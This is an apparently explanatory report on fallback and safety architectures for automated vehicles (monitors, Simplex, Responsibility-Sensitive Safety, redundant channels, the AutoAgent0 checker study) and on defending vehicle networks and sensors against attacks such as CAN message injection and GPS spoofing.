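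*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check of the network's internal values. Researchers first identify the meaningful features that the network uses to produce its answer, and the monitor rejects an answer if those features are absent. This could catch a confident answer based on the wrong part of the image. It would not help if the network detected the expected features in the wrong object.

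Independent sensors reduce the overlap between failures but do not remove it, since heavy rain can impair cameras and lidar together. Networks trained on the same recordings may also have the same gaps, even if they use different sensors.

In some crashes, a monitor already in use on the road has failed to warn the driver in time. Tesla's driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (FSD) perceives the road only through cameras and has a function that should detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, examined nine incidents, one of them fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents.

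The agency has since asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, warn the driver and disengage, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)). These times matter as much as the detection rate. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes one second to react travels 30 metres before braking and another 64 metres while decelerating to a stop at 7 metres per second squared. The warning therefore has to come when the car is still more than three seconds away from a stationary obstacle to prevent a collision.

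## What should the car do when a fault or an error is detected?

A car that detects a fault while moving has to bring itself to a stop with the parts that still work. It cannot switch off its driving system, because it still has to steer and brake, and a driver may not take over in time. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car at 30 metres per second that suddenly goes straight on crosses the lane marking after about one second. A distracted driver may need about ten seconds to return their attention to the road, according to studies that Becker and colleagues cite, and a robotaxi has no driver.

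### Fail-safe, degraded and fail-operational behaviour

A *fail-safe* system responds to a fault by entering a state that stays safe without further action. For example, a train that loses its control signal can brake and wait on a track that the signalling system keeps clear. A system in *degraded* operation keeps running with less capability, as when a car drives more slowly after losing one of its lidars. A *fail-operational* system continues to provide its function after a fault, which usually requires a second set of parts.

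A parking function that moves the car at walking pace can be fail-safe, since stopping at once rarely endangers anyone. On a motorway, steering and braking have to be fail-operational at least until the car has stopped. Braking gently at 3 metres per second squared from 30 metres per second takes 10 seconds and 150 metres. Driving on at half that speed to an exit 2 kilometres away takes more than two minutes, and the remaining parts have to work throughout.

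### The minimal risk condition

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car reaches this state through a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes the condition as the state with the least risk in the current situation, which may still be unsafe. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a car may have to stop, including a failed power supply, a lost radio link, flash ice and situations that its designers never considered.

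A standard from ISO (2024) distinguishes between stopping in the traffic lane and stopping on the road shoulder. Stopping in the lane is easier for a damaged car, but on a motorway it leaves an obstacle in the path of fast traffic. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second needs about 94 metres to stop, and may not see the stopped car in time if it is around a bend or hidden by a truck that changes lanes at the last moment. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a car which stops without assessing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the stop turns out to be safe.

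Moving the car again is risky too. The EU regulation lets a remote operator request a manoeuvre at up to 6 km/h but not drive the car, so covering 100 metres to a lay-by takes at least a minute. Kröger and Brettin warn that the connection may drop on the way, the damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect it to move. They suggest that a car should perhaps not drive where stopping would be unacceptably dangerous, even if it can handle the driving. Their analysis is qualitative, gives no probabilities, and covers five of the causes, which they worked through with at most eight participants.

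One cause can also stop many cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some of Waymo's robotaxis ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco in July 2026. Kröger and Brettin warn that a road shoulder may not have enough room for several stopped vehicles.

A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation refers to a *mitigated* risk condition and leaves largely open where the car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance in which the possible end states range from a stop in the lane to the nearest parking spot. *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft by the engineering association SAE, notes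 that manufacturers do not have to report a stop in an "unsafe location", a term the draft does not define. A car stranded in a motorway lane may therefore meet the required condition.

### Simplex and the last moment to switch

The *Simplex* architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. Its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It works in four steps:

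1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates every state the car could reach before the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the car safe from all of those states, the command goes to the brakes and steering.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately.

Written as a condition, the car may carry out command u in state x only if

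R(x, u) ⊆ S

where R(x, u) is the reachable set up to the next check, and S is the set of states from which the simple controller provably keeps the car safe.

For example, a car approaches a stationary truck at 20 metres per second. The simple controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more, and the brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the command. The car travels 6 metres before the brakes respond and 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs 39.3 metres to stop. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the complex controller may stay in charge only while the truck is at least 41.3 metres away. At 41 metres the monitor has to switch to the simple controller. If it waited for the next check, the car would hit the truck at about 7 km/h.

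The guarantee in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) requires that the car start in a state that has a safe action, and that this action lead to another state that has one. If both conditions hold, the car always has a safe action available, however badly the network behaves.

The size of S determines how useful the complex controller can be. If engineers can prove only 6 metres per second squared of braking on a road that allows 8, the monitor intervenes earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system for mobile robots that calculates the safe region for the current conditions and chooses among several simple controllers. The system remained safe under injected faults, but a robot following a path faces far fewer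 surprises than a car in traffic.

The monitor can return control once the car is safe and stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. Engineers usually require a larger margin to switch back than to switch over, so that the two controllers do not alternate several times a second.

### When the network has not seen the truck

The example assumed that the monitor knew the distance to the truck. If it gets that distance from a network that has missed the truck, it will never switch. *Perception Simplex*, the predecessor of Bansal and colleagues' design, therefore adds a conventional obstacle detector that groups lidar points without using a neural network. Its developers derived a geometric condition under which it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

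y ≥ k·x + b

The values k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the detector finds an obstacle 0.6 metres high from 40 metres away, which is just enough distance for the car in the example to stop from 20 metres per second. It finds a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, only within 10 metres. To guarantee stopping for that person, the car could drive no faster than about 33 km/h.

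The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and the system's only response is a full stop. Synergistic Simplex aims to avoid unnecessary stops. When a plan violates a safety constraint, the safety layer sends the constraint to the learned planner and asks for a new plan. The layer accepts the new plan only if the plan passes the same check, and otherwise carries out its own safe action. Every command must still pass the check, so the guarantee holds as long as replanning finishes while the safe action is still available.

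Bansal and colleagues also let the safety layer use some learned outputs, such as the lane's position, although conventional safety designs forbid this. They treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both may use the same sensor data, so low sun could impair both at once, and their failures may not be statistically independent.

### A checker with a veto

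An independent checker can sometimes replace a second controller. It tests the planner's proposals against written rules and vetoes those that break them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this kind of design *shielding*, which may also modify a command instead of rejecting it. The planner can be a large network because checking a plan is much easier than finding a good one. The car still needs a fallback, usually braking, for when no plan passes.

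The best-known rules are those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a way of breaking safety down into concrete conditions that a system can check. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

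d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the rear car accelerating at up to a during that time and then braking at b_min or more, while the front car brakes at b_max or less.

Take two cars at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The distance is

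15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.25 = 39.1 metres

or a gap of 1.3 seconds. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change in the assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 39.1 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 50.3 m |
| The response time is 1 second | 60.1 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 4 m/s², as on a wet road | 79.1 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 95.3 m |

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must respond within time ρ and then brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if it does, it will never hit the car in front, because the gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and the distance at that moment is just enough for the prescribed response. The formula gives a switching condition like the one in Simplex, but also accounts for the front car's motion. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023)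 confirms the result with a machine-checked proof, which also covers cars driving towards each other.

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. A very large b_max avoids this but makes the car leave gaps that would disrupt traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. The rules aim only to ensure that the car does not cause a collision, so other drivers can still hit it. The formula also needs correct distances and speeds, and if perception misses the car in front, there is no gap to check.

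### Two full driving channels

A more expensive design gives the car two or more complete channels, each with its own sensors, computer, power supply and connection to the brakes and steering. Typically, one channel drives while another keeps a plan for a safe stop ready. Duplicating only the processors is not enough, because a broken camera or blown fuse that they share could still disable both.

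The car has to combine the channels' results, and *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) surveys ways to do this, including simple logical rules. Suppose that two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles and report a false obstacle in 0.1% of frames, independently of each other. If the car responds when either detector reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles but reacts to a false one in about 0.2% of frames. If it requires both to agree, false reactions almost disappear, but it misses about 2% of obstacles. Trajectories are harder to combine, because one channel may pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, and the average of these two safe paths then leads into the obstacle.

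ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety requirement between redundant, independent elements, a method called ASIL decomposition. They can split an ASIL D requirement into B and B, C and A, or D and ordinary quality management (QM). If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two levels add up to the original one. Each element must be able to meet the requirement on its own, and engineers must show that no single cause can disable both. The split can relax how strictly they must develop each element, but not the limit on random hardware failures.

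The obvious choice is to assign QM to the planner and ASIL D to the checker, since nobody knows how to develop a large planning network to ASIL D. But the checker must then be able to prevent the hazard alone, which includes perceiving the obstacle and stopping the car.

### How common causes limit redundancy

If two channels each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in an hour and fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. These failures alone contribute 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 500 times as much. A third channel hardly helps:

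| Channels | Share of common-cause failures | Chance that all fail in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0% | 10⁻¹² |
| 3 | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Common causes that can make both channels in a car fail at once include a shared power supply, a faulty software update, heavy rain and a gap in both channels' training data. Making the channels different is therefore more useful than adding copies. Kröger and Brettin cite experience from nuclear power, where achieving extremely low failure probabilities required emergency diesel generators of different designs, not just more generators.

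Mobileye's argument about perception has the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour and say that, with independent sensing subsystems, about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to validate sensing. By the rule of three, 100,000 hours without a failure bound a subsystem's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95% confidence, and multiplying two such rates gives 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. Ruling out even a small share of common failures at this level would take far more than 100,000 hours of data.

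How quickly the car responds also matters. If it detects that one channel has failed and stops within two minutes, the other channel has only a 3 × 10⁻⁶ chance of failing in that time. If a fault in the standby channel can go undetected for up to 100 hours, there is up to a 1% chance that the channel has already failed when the car needs it, and the probability of losing both channels rises to as much as 10⁻⁶ per hour. The car therefore has to test the standby channel regularly.

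### Modular stacks and end-to-end networks

A modular stack makes fallbacks easier to design because it produces intermediate results, such as an object list, that a monitor can check. Engineers can also write requirements for each module and trace a wrong manoeuvre to the module that caused it. But each module passes on only the information its designers planned for. If the object list records only "pedestrian, 2 metres from the kerb", the planner cannot take into account that the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

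A single network that turns sensor data into a trajectory can learn to use such cues, and its training optimises the driving instead of each intermediate step. But engineers cannot easily tell why it produced a particular trajectory, and it may perform badly in unusual situations. *AutoAgent0* (2026) cites the Fail2Drive benchmark, on which the performance of seven driving models fell by an average of 16.3% in rare situations. Cheng and colleagues describe compromises, such as a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead and leaves planning to conventional software.

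Carmakers can also combine the two, as in the production computer that Saito and colleagues describe, which uses the modular trajectory to check the end-to-end one. Because both trajectories depend on the same perception network, such a checker can guarantee at most that a plan obeys the rules for the scene in the network's output. It can catch a planner that steers towards a detected pedestrian, but it will accept a path straight through a pedestrian the network has missed. To catch that error, the checker needs its own source of information, such as the lidar detector in Perception Simplex.

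### AutoAgent0

*AutoAgent0*, an October 2026 study by researchers at UCLA, Carnegie Mellon and two other universities, tested how much a separate checker and a recovery planner can improve existing driving networks. In the main tests, the driving network was SparseDriveV2, which uses only cameras. A separate detector that also uses lidar gave the checker a list of objects, and further checks, some by a vision-language model, corrected the list.

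The checker gives each proposed trajectory a score:

N × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

N is 0 if the checker predicts a collision within the next few seconds, D measures whether the path ends on the road, and P is 0 if the car would come too close to a pedestrian. T stands for the time to a possible collision, E for progress and L for lane keeping. A trajectory passes if its score is at least 0.43.

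If no trajectory passes the checker, a vision-language model selects one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle in the next lane. A program then generates trajectories for that manoeuvre, and the checker tests them. If the checker rejects them, the model receives the reasons and can try again, with at most three attempts in the main comparison. If every attempt fails, the car brakes.

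The tests used Fail2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator:

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the checker | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the checker and corrected object list | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with true object data from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

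The checker alone prevented most collisions but often left the car stuck. Recovery planning got it moving again but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking. Which version is better depends on how dangerous it is to remain stopped. Giving the system perfect object data raised success by another 7 percentage points, so perception errors still limited it. Part of the improvement may come from the separate detector's extra modules for pedestrians and static obstacles, which were trained for this benchmark.

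The layer also helped other driving networks. It raised the success rate of UniAD, an older network, from 32% to 69%, but that of BridgeDrive only from 85% to 90.3%. On a second, photorealistic benchmark, SparseDriveV2 improved from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the ride became less comfortable.

Passing the checker does not prove that a trajectory is safe. A plan that fails the time-to-collision test because of another vehicle can still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass if the checker predicts no collision within its shorter time limit. This check is weaker than the RSS rule, which requires a response whenever the gap is too small.

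The study also compared AutoAgent0 with an RSS-based layer on 160 routes. RSS lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, while AutoAgent0 raised it to 83.8%. However, RSS could not veto the original plan in this test. When RSS requested braking, the car followed the request only if braking also scored higher than the original plan. In one run, RSS requested braking for animals crossing the road, but the original plan scored higher and the car hit them.

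The most serious limit is time, because the simulator pauses while the vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre. This took a median of 4.2 seconds with the model Opus 5, in which time a real car at 50 km/h would travel 58 metres. Opus 5 runs on remote servers, so the car would also depend on its radio link. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model run on the researchers' own hardware, took a median of 8.9 seconds in a separate timing test and led to 0.21 collisions per route. The driving network and the checker were also slow, taking medians of about 0.4 and 0.08 seconds respectively on data-centre GPUs. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not show that the car would be protected during such delays, and that a real car would need a separate low-level safety controller running all the time.

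## How can an attack on one layer endanger the whole vehicle?

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of critical functions in an unaltered 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They got in through the radio, according to *Robust and Secure Resource Management for Automotive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kukkala, 2022). The radio had an external data link and a connection to both of the car's CAN (Controller Area Network) buses, the usual network between a car's control units. The researchers sent messages to the radio over the data link and relayed them to the buses.

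A CAN message carries an identifier that describes its content but nothing that proves who sent it, so a control unit acts on any well-formed command it receives. A weakness in the Jeep's entertainment software could therefore affect the motion of the whole vehicle, even though nothing was wrong with its brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles over the weakness.

Kukkala describes a 2010 attack, before the Jeep case, in which researchers with physical access to a car controlled several of its systems over the CAN bus. They later did the same remotely. Another group sent false messages from an app on a phone connected to the car by Bluetooth.

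### Which parts are exposed?

A car with automated driving has more exposed parts than the Jeep, because it also relies on sensors, maps and neural networks:

| Part | What an attacker could do | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| In-vehicle network | Send false commands or block genuine ones | Message authentication, intrusion detection |
| Control-unit software | Replace the program that brakes or steers | Secure boot, signed updates |
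| Cameras, lidar and radar | Make objects appear, disappear or look different | Comparing different sensors |
| Satellite positioning | Shift the position the car calculates | Comparing it with cameras and the car's own motion |
| Maps | Add or remove roads and obstacles | Signed map data, comparison with sensors |
| Radio links to other cars and the roadside | Report false speeds or traffic jams | Digital signatures, plausibility checks |
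| Weights of the neural networks | Change what the car recognises | Signed models, tests while driving |

### Message authentication

A message authentication code is a short number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation, and discards the message if the results differ. The calculation also includes a counter or a random number, so an attacker cannot record a genuine braking command and resend it later. If the Jeep's brakes had required such a code, and the radio had not had the key, the brakes would not have acted on the radio's commands. But the code does not help if an attacker takes over a control unit that has the key.

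Kukkala calculates how long the code must be. An attacker who guesses a code of k bits succeeds with a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. A message sent every p milliseconds gives the attacker 3,600,000/p guesses an hour. Limiting successful guesses to the ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ per hour requires

2⁻ᵏ × 3,600,000 / p ≤ 10⁻⁸

For a message sent every millisecond, k must be at least 49 bits. The formula is not very sensitive to its assumptions, since allowing an attacker four guesses per genuine message would raise this minimum by only two bits. However, it applies a target for random hardware failures to attacks, which are not random.

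A standard CAN message carries up to 64 bits of data, so a 49-bit authentication code would leave only 15. Engineers can shorten the code, send it in a separate message, or use a network with larger messages. Wang and colleagues studied codes on CAN and on networks that have larger messages and give each one a fixed time slot. On the time-slot networks, they had the sender release the key some time after the message. This makes keys easier to share, but the receiver can't verify the message until the key arrives.

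### Why encryption competes with deadlines

An authentication code proves where a message came from, and encryption hides its content. Both take processor time for the sender and the receiver. Kukkala found that encrypting one 16-byte block with AES, the most common encryption standard, took 0.35 milliseconds with a 128-bit key and 0.415 milliseconds with a 256-bit key on a processor similar to those in cars.

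At that speed, encrypting a 32-byte message with a 256-bit key takes 0.83 milliseconds, and decrypting it takes just as long. *Experimental Evaluation of Cryptography Overhead in Automotive Safety Critical Communication* (2018) cites 2.5 milliseconds as the strictest limit on the delay between two control units. Encrypting and decrypting the message would together use two-thirds of that. Encrypting a message every 5 milliseconds also occupies about 17% of a processor core. In an example with four control units and 12 applications, encrypting everything with 256-bit keys overloaded two of the units, and four applications missed their deadlines.

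These times probably overstate the delay in many cars. The same processor calculated a hash, or digital fingerprint, of one block in 2.68 microseconds, about 130 times faster than it encrypted one. AES is not normally that much slower than hashing, so the measurement may include set-up work. Many car chips also have dedicated encryption circuits. The conflict with deadlines is most serious on small, old or busy control units.

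### SEDAN

*SEDAN* (Kukkala, Pasricha and Bradley, 2020) deals with this conflict by choosing key sizes and message schedules together. Wang and colleagues explain that if engineers add security after settling the software design, there may be no time left for it, and if they settle the security first, they may find no workable software design.

SEDAN is for networks with fixed time slots. Before release, it works as follows:

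1. It distributes the tasks so that the control units are about equally busy, and groups their data into messages.
2. It gives each message a minimum key size based on its ASIL: 128 bits for A and B, 192 for C and 256 for D.
3. It checks that no control unit is more than 100% busy and that no message misses its deadline.
4. It then tries larger keys for the less critical messages and keeps the changes that still pass this check.

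While the car is in use, the control units agree on a new secret key for each drive. This takes up to 0.24 seconds, compared with 3.72 seconds for an older method of similar strength. Idle control units can also prepare keys for later drives.

Kukkala tested SEDAN on three simulated systems based on data from a 2016 Chevrolet Camaro. The table compares it with an existing method that uses one key size for everything, and counts the messages that fell short of SEDAN's security requirements:

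| System | 128-bit keys | 192-bit keys | 256-bit keys | SEDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 control units, 77 tasks | 28 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 control units, 126 tasks | 45 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 control units, 243 tasks | 96 | 31 | 0 | 0 |

The existing method met the requirements with 256-bit keys but missed deadlines, while SEDAN missed none.

The improvement in security is smaller than it appears in the table, because the shortfalls follow from SEDAN's own rule that an ASIL D message needs a 256-bit key. Kukkala acknowledges that 128-bit keys count as very secure today, and gives future quantum computers as the reason for longer ones. Encryption with a 128-bit key takes only 16% less time than with a 256-bit key, so the choice of key sizes cannot explain most of the gain in speed. Kukkala attributes much of it to avoiding the existing method's delayed release of keys. SEDAN also builds its authentication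 codes with MD5, an old hash function that cryptographers no longer recommend, so a new car would need a different one.

### Authenticating only some messages

Ranjbar and colleagues propose authenticating only as many messages as safety requires. An attacker could still change the unauthenticated messages, but engineers would use reachable sets to prove that these changes cannot take the vehicle out of its safe states. They give no worked example, but the earlier case of a car approaching a stopped truck can illustrate the idea.

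The car travels 2 metres between distance readings, brakes fully once a reading falls below 40 metres, and needs up to 33.3 metres to stop. Readings may be wrong by 2 metres. Suppose an attacker replaces every unauthenticated reading with "road clear". Then only an authenticated reading can start the braking, and once braking has started, only an authenticated reading can end it.

| Authenticated readings | Latest point at which braking starts | Smallest remaining gap |
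|---|---|---|
| Every one | 36 m | 2.7 m |
| Every second one | 34 m | 0.7 m |
| Every third one | 32 m | Collision |

Authenticating half the readings is therefore enough to stop in time, and halves the work.

However, the attacker could also send a false reading of 10 metres and make the car brake hard when the road ahead is clear. Ranjbar and colleagues expect attacks on unprotected messages to reduce performance without making the car unsafe, but sudden braking can cause a crash if another car is close behind. The safe set has to account for following traffic, or the car must brake hard only on authenticated readings. An attacker may also flood the network so that authenticated readings never arrive, so the car has to treat missing readings as a fault and start a safe stop.

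### Intrusion detection by reconstruction error

An intrusion detection system monitors the network for signs of an attack. Some systems look for known attack patterns, so they raise few false alarms but miss new kinds of attack. Others learn what normal traffic looks like and report deviations. Sudeep Pasricha's group at Colorado State University has developed three systems of the second kind.

Like some image monitors, *INDRA* (Kukkala, Thiruloga and Pasricha, 2020) uses an autoencoder, in this case to compress and rebuild messages. The autoencoder is trained only on normal traffic, so it should rebuild manipulated messages with larger errors. A message usually contains several signals, such as a motor's speed and current. INDRA scales each signal to between 0 and 1, squares the difference between its original and rebuilt values, and uses the largest result as the message's score.

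For example, if a message contains the values 0.40, 0.62 and 0.90 and the network rebuilds them as 0.41, 0.60 and 0.55, the squared errors are 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.1225. The score is 0.1225, which exceeds the threshold of 0.002 that the researchers use in one illustration, so INDRA raises an alarm and identifies the third signal as suspicious.

The main tests used a threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the errors on normal data held out from training. A higher threshold would miss attacks that change a signal slowly, and a lower one would cause more false alarms. The network examines 20 consecutive messages at a time, which helps it detect an attacker replaying old messages whose values are individually normal.

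*LSTM Self-Attention based Anomaly Detection in Embedded Automotive Platforms* (Kukkala et al., 2021) presents LATTE, which predicts the next message instead of rebuilding the current one. A second model learns a boundary around the prediction errors from normal traffic, and LATTE raises an alarm when an error falls outside it. TENET, described in Kukkala's 2022 dissertation, also predicts the next message, but with a much smaller network that processes many messages in parallel.

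| | INDRA | LATTE | TENET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages examined together | 20 | 32 | 64 |
| Basis for an alarm | Fixed threshold | Boundary around normal errors | Decision tree trained on examples of attacks |
| Memory | 443 KB | 1,439 KB | 60 KB |
| Time per message, original tests | 73 µs | 194 µs | 250 µs |
| Time per message, TENET's comparison | 482 µs | 259 µs | 250 µs |

TENET missed 33% fewer manipulated messages than INDRA but 7% more than LATTE, so its main advantage over LATTE is its size. Ranjbar and colleagues report that TENET is 48% faster than INDRA, but this is true only of the later measurement. In INDRA's own tests, on the same type of Jetson board, INDRA took less than a third of TENET's time. The comparison of missed attacks is not entirely fair either, because TENET's decision tree learned from labelled attacks, while INDRA and LATTE learned only from normal traffic.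 TENET may therefore do worse on attacks unlike the ones it learned from.

How many attacks INDRA detects is also unclear. Ranjbar and colleagues give detection rates above 80% for many attacks, but the INDRA paper reports accuracy, the share of all messages that the system classifies correctly. If 5% of messages are malicious, a system that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate.

All three studies used the same dataset from Bosch and its subsidiary ETAS. It contains ten message types modelled on real traffic, with simulated attacks. A real car has many more types, and its traffic varies with the driver, the road and the weather. INDRA also needs a separate network for each message type and does not check whether signals in different messages agree. It might therefore miss an attacker who changes the reported speed slowly and plausibly, even if the wheel sensors report a different speed.

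Later research has tried other kinds of neural network, including the transformers and generative networks covered in *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025). *Temporal transformer CAN encoder with federated lightweight heads for anomaly detection* (2026) combines a transformer with federated learning, in which participants train parts of a model on their own data and share the results instead of the data. This is useful for cars because message formats differ between models and manufacturers keep them secret. But it also gives attackers a new target, since a hacked participant could contribute false training results.

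### Ten false alarms a second

If a detector checks 1,000 message sequences a second and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones, it raises about 10 false alarms a second, or 36,000 an hour. Ranjbar and colleagues put INDRA's false-alarm rate below 1%, but the original paper reports up to 2.5%, or up to 25 false alarms a second at the same checking speed. Most cars are never attacked, so nearly every alarm would be false. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, the detector could wrongly flag only one sequence in 3.6 billion.

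Even if the cars only record these alarms, a million cars that each drive an hour a day produce 36 billion of them daily, too many for people to investigate. Requiring several suspicious messages in a row has the same limits here as it does for perception monitors, because an unusual manoeuvre can affect many consecutive messages.

LATTE discards suspicious messages before they reach the processor. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would discard one genuine message in 100. A controller can usually tolerate these losses if they are spread out. But emergency braking is rare in normal driving data, so a detector may be most likely to discard genuine messages during emergency braking, when they matter most.

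Simple rules can catch some attacks with far fewer false alarms than a learned detector. Engineers know how often each regular message should arrive, so a counter can reveal an attacker who floods the network. Another rule can reject a speed signal that jumps by 20 km/h within 10 milliseconds, since no car accelerates that fast. The learned detector is then needed only for attacks that break none of these rules.

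### False sensor data and false positions

Authentication doesn't help when the sensor receives false information. If someone alters a road sign, the camera sends a correctly authenticated image of the altered sign.

Satellite positioning is particularly exposed because civilian GPS signals are weak and unencrypted, so an attacker can broadcast counterfeit ones. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), which Ranjbar and colleagues cite, found that this spoofing is easier when the car is accelerating or driving fast, and that it can quickly take an automated car off course. Other sensors do not always prevent this, because an attacker can match the false signals to the car's motion.

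A car can compare positions from several satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo, and reject those that disagree, but this defence fails if the attacker imitates all of them. The car can also reject a position that would require impossible acceleration, but a slow drift passes this check. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres of space on each side. If the false position drifts sideways by 10 centimetres a second and the car follows it, the car reaches the lane marking in eight seconds.

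A camera that detects the lane markings measures the car's position independently, and a more accurate camera makes the car more secure. Suppose the camera is accurate to 0.2 metres and the positioning system, when not under attack, to 0.3 metres. Their measurements can then differ by up to 0.5 metres without an attack, so the car raises an alarm only when the difference is larger. An attacker can shift the position by at most 0.7 metres without causing an alarm, because the camera may be wrong by 0.2 metres in the same direction. The car stays in its lane, with 0.1 metres to spare. If the camera is accurate only to 0.4 metres, the undetected shift can reach 1.1 metres, and the car can leave its lane.

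The comparison limits how far an attacker can move the car, and engineers can include that limit in a reachable set like any other sensor error. Bonab and Sargolzaei (2025) apply the same idea to cars that follow each other closely and share their speeds by radio. Their controller compares the sensor readings with a prediction from a model of the car. According to Ranjbar and colleagues, its safety proof holds as long as the false data stay within a limit. An attacker has no reason to respect that limit, so the car must enforce it by rejecting larger deviations.

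Standards for radio messages between cars require digital signatures, but a signature does not prove that a message is true. In a Sybil attack, one attacker uses many identities with valid credentials, for example to report a traffic jam that does not exist. The receiving car can check such reports against its own sensors, but only for the part of the road they cover. It can check maps in the same way. Signatures on map data protect it from changes in transit, but not from false entries at the source.

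Learned detectors can also check sensor data for manipulation. Ranjbar and colleagues describe one by Sboui, Hadded and colleagues (2024) that checks lidar data with an autoencoder and needs only 98 KB of memory. It classified 90.2% of the test cases correctly, against 85.1% for an earlier method. At that rate, a detector that classified ten scans a second would be wrong about once a second. The researchers inserted the anomalies into recorded data themselves, whereas a real attacker would try to make them look normal. A powerful autoencoder may also reconstruct an abnormal scan so well that the reconstruction error does not reveal it.

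### Deliberate hardware faults

A person with access to a chip can deliberately cause faults in it. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, using a small commercial accelerator that ran three image classifiers. With a coil placed close to the chip, they applied about 16,000 single electromagnetic pulses to find sensitive settings and 1,536 more at the sensitive spots.

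Some pulses had no measurable effect, some slightly reduced accuracy, and some made the device hang until the researchers switched it off and on. The most dangerous pulses reduced accuracy to below 5% on all later images until someone reloaded the network. This happened in 18% to 31% of trials at the sensitive spots, and the device reported no error.

A pulse could also cause this lasting damage while the accelerator was idle with the network already loaded, so a check at loading time isn't enough. Recalculating a checksum of the weights while driving would require reading back the accelerator's internal state, and this accelerator has no documented way to do that. Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly running a reference image with a known result. If the test takes 10 milliseconds and runs once a second, it uses 1% of the accelerator's time and can reveal a lasting fault within about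 a second. A car at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres in that time, so it still needs another sensor or a cautious fallback.

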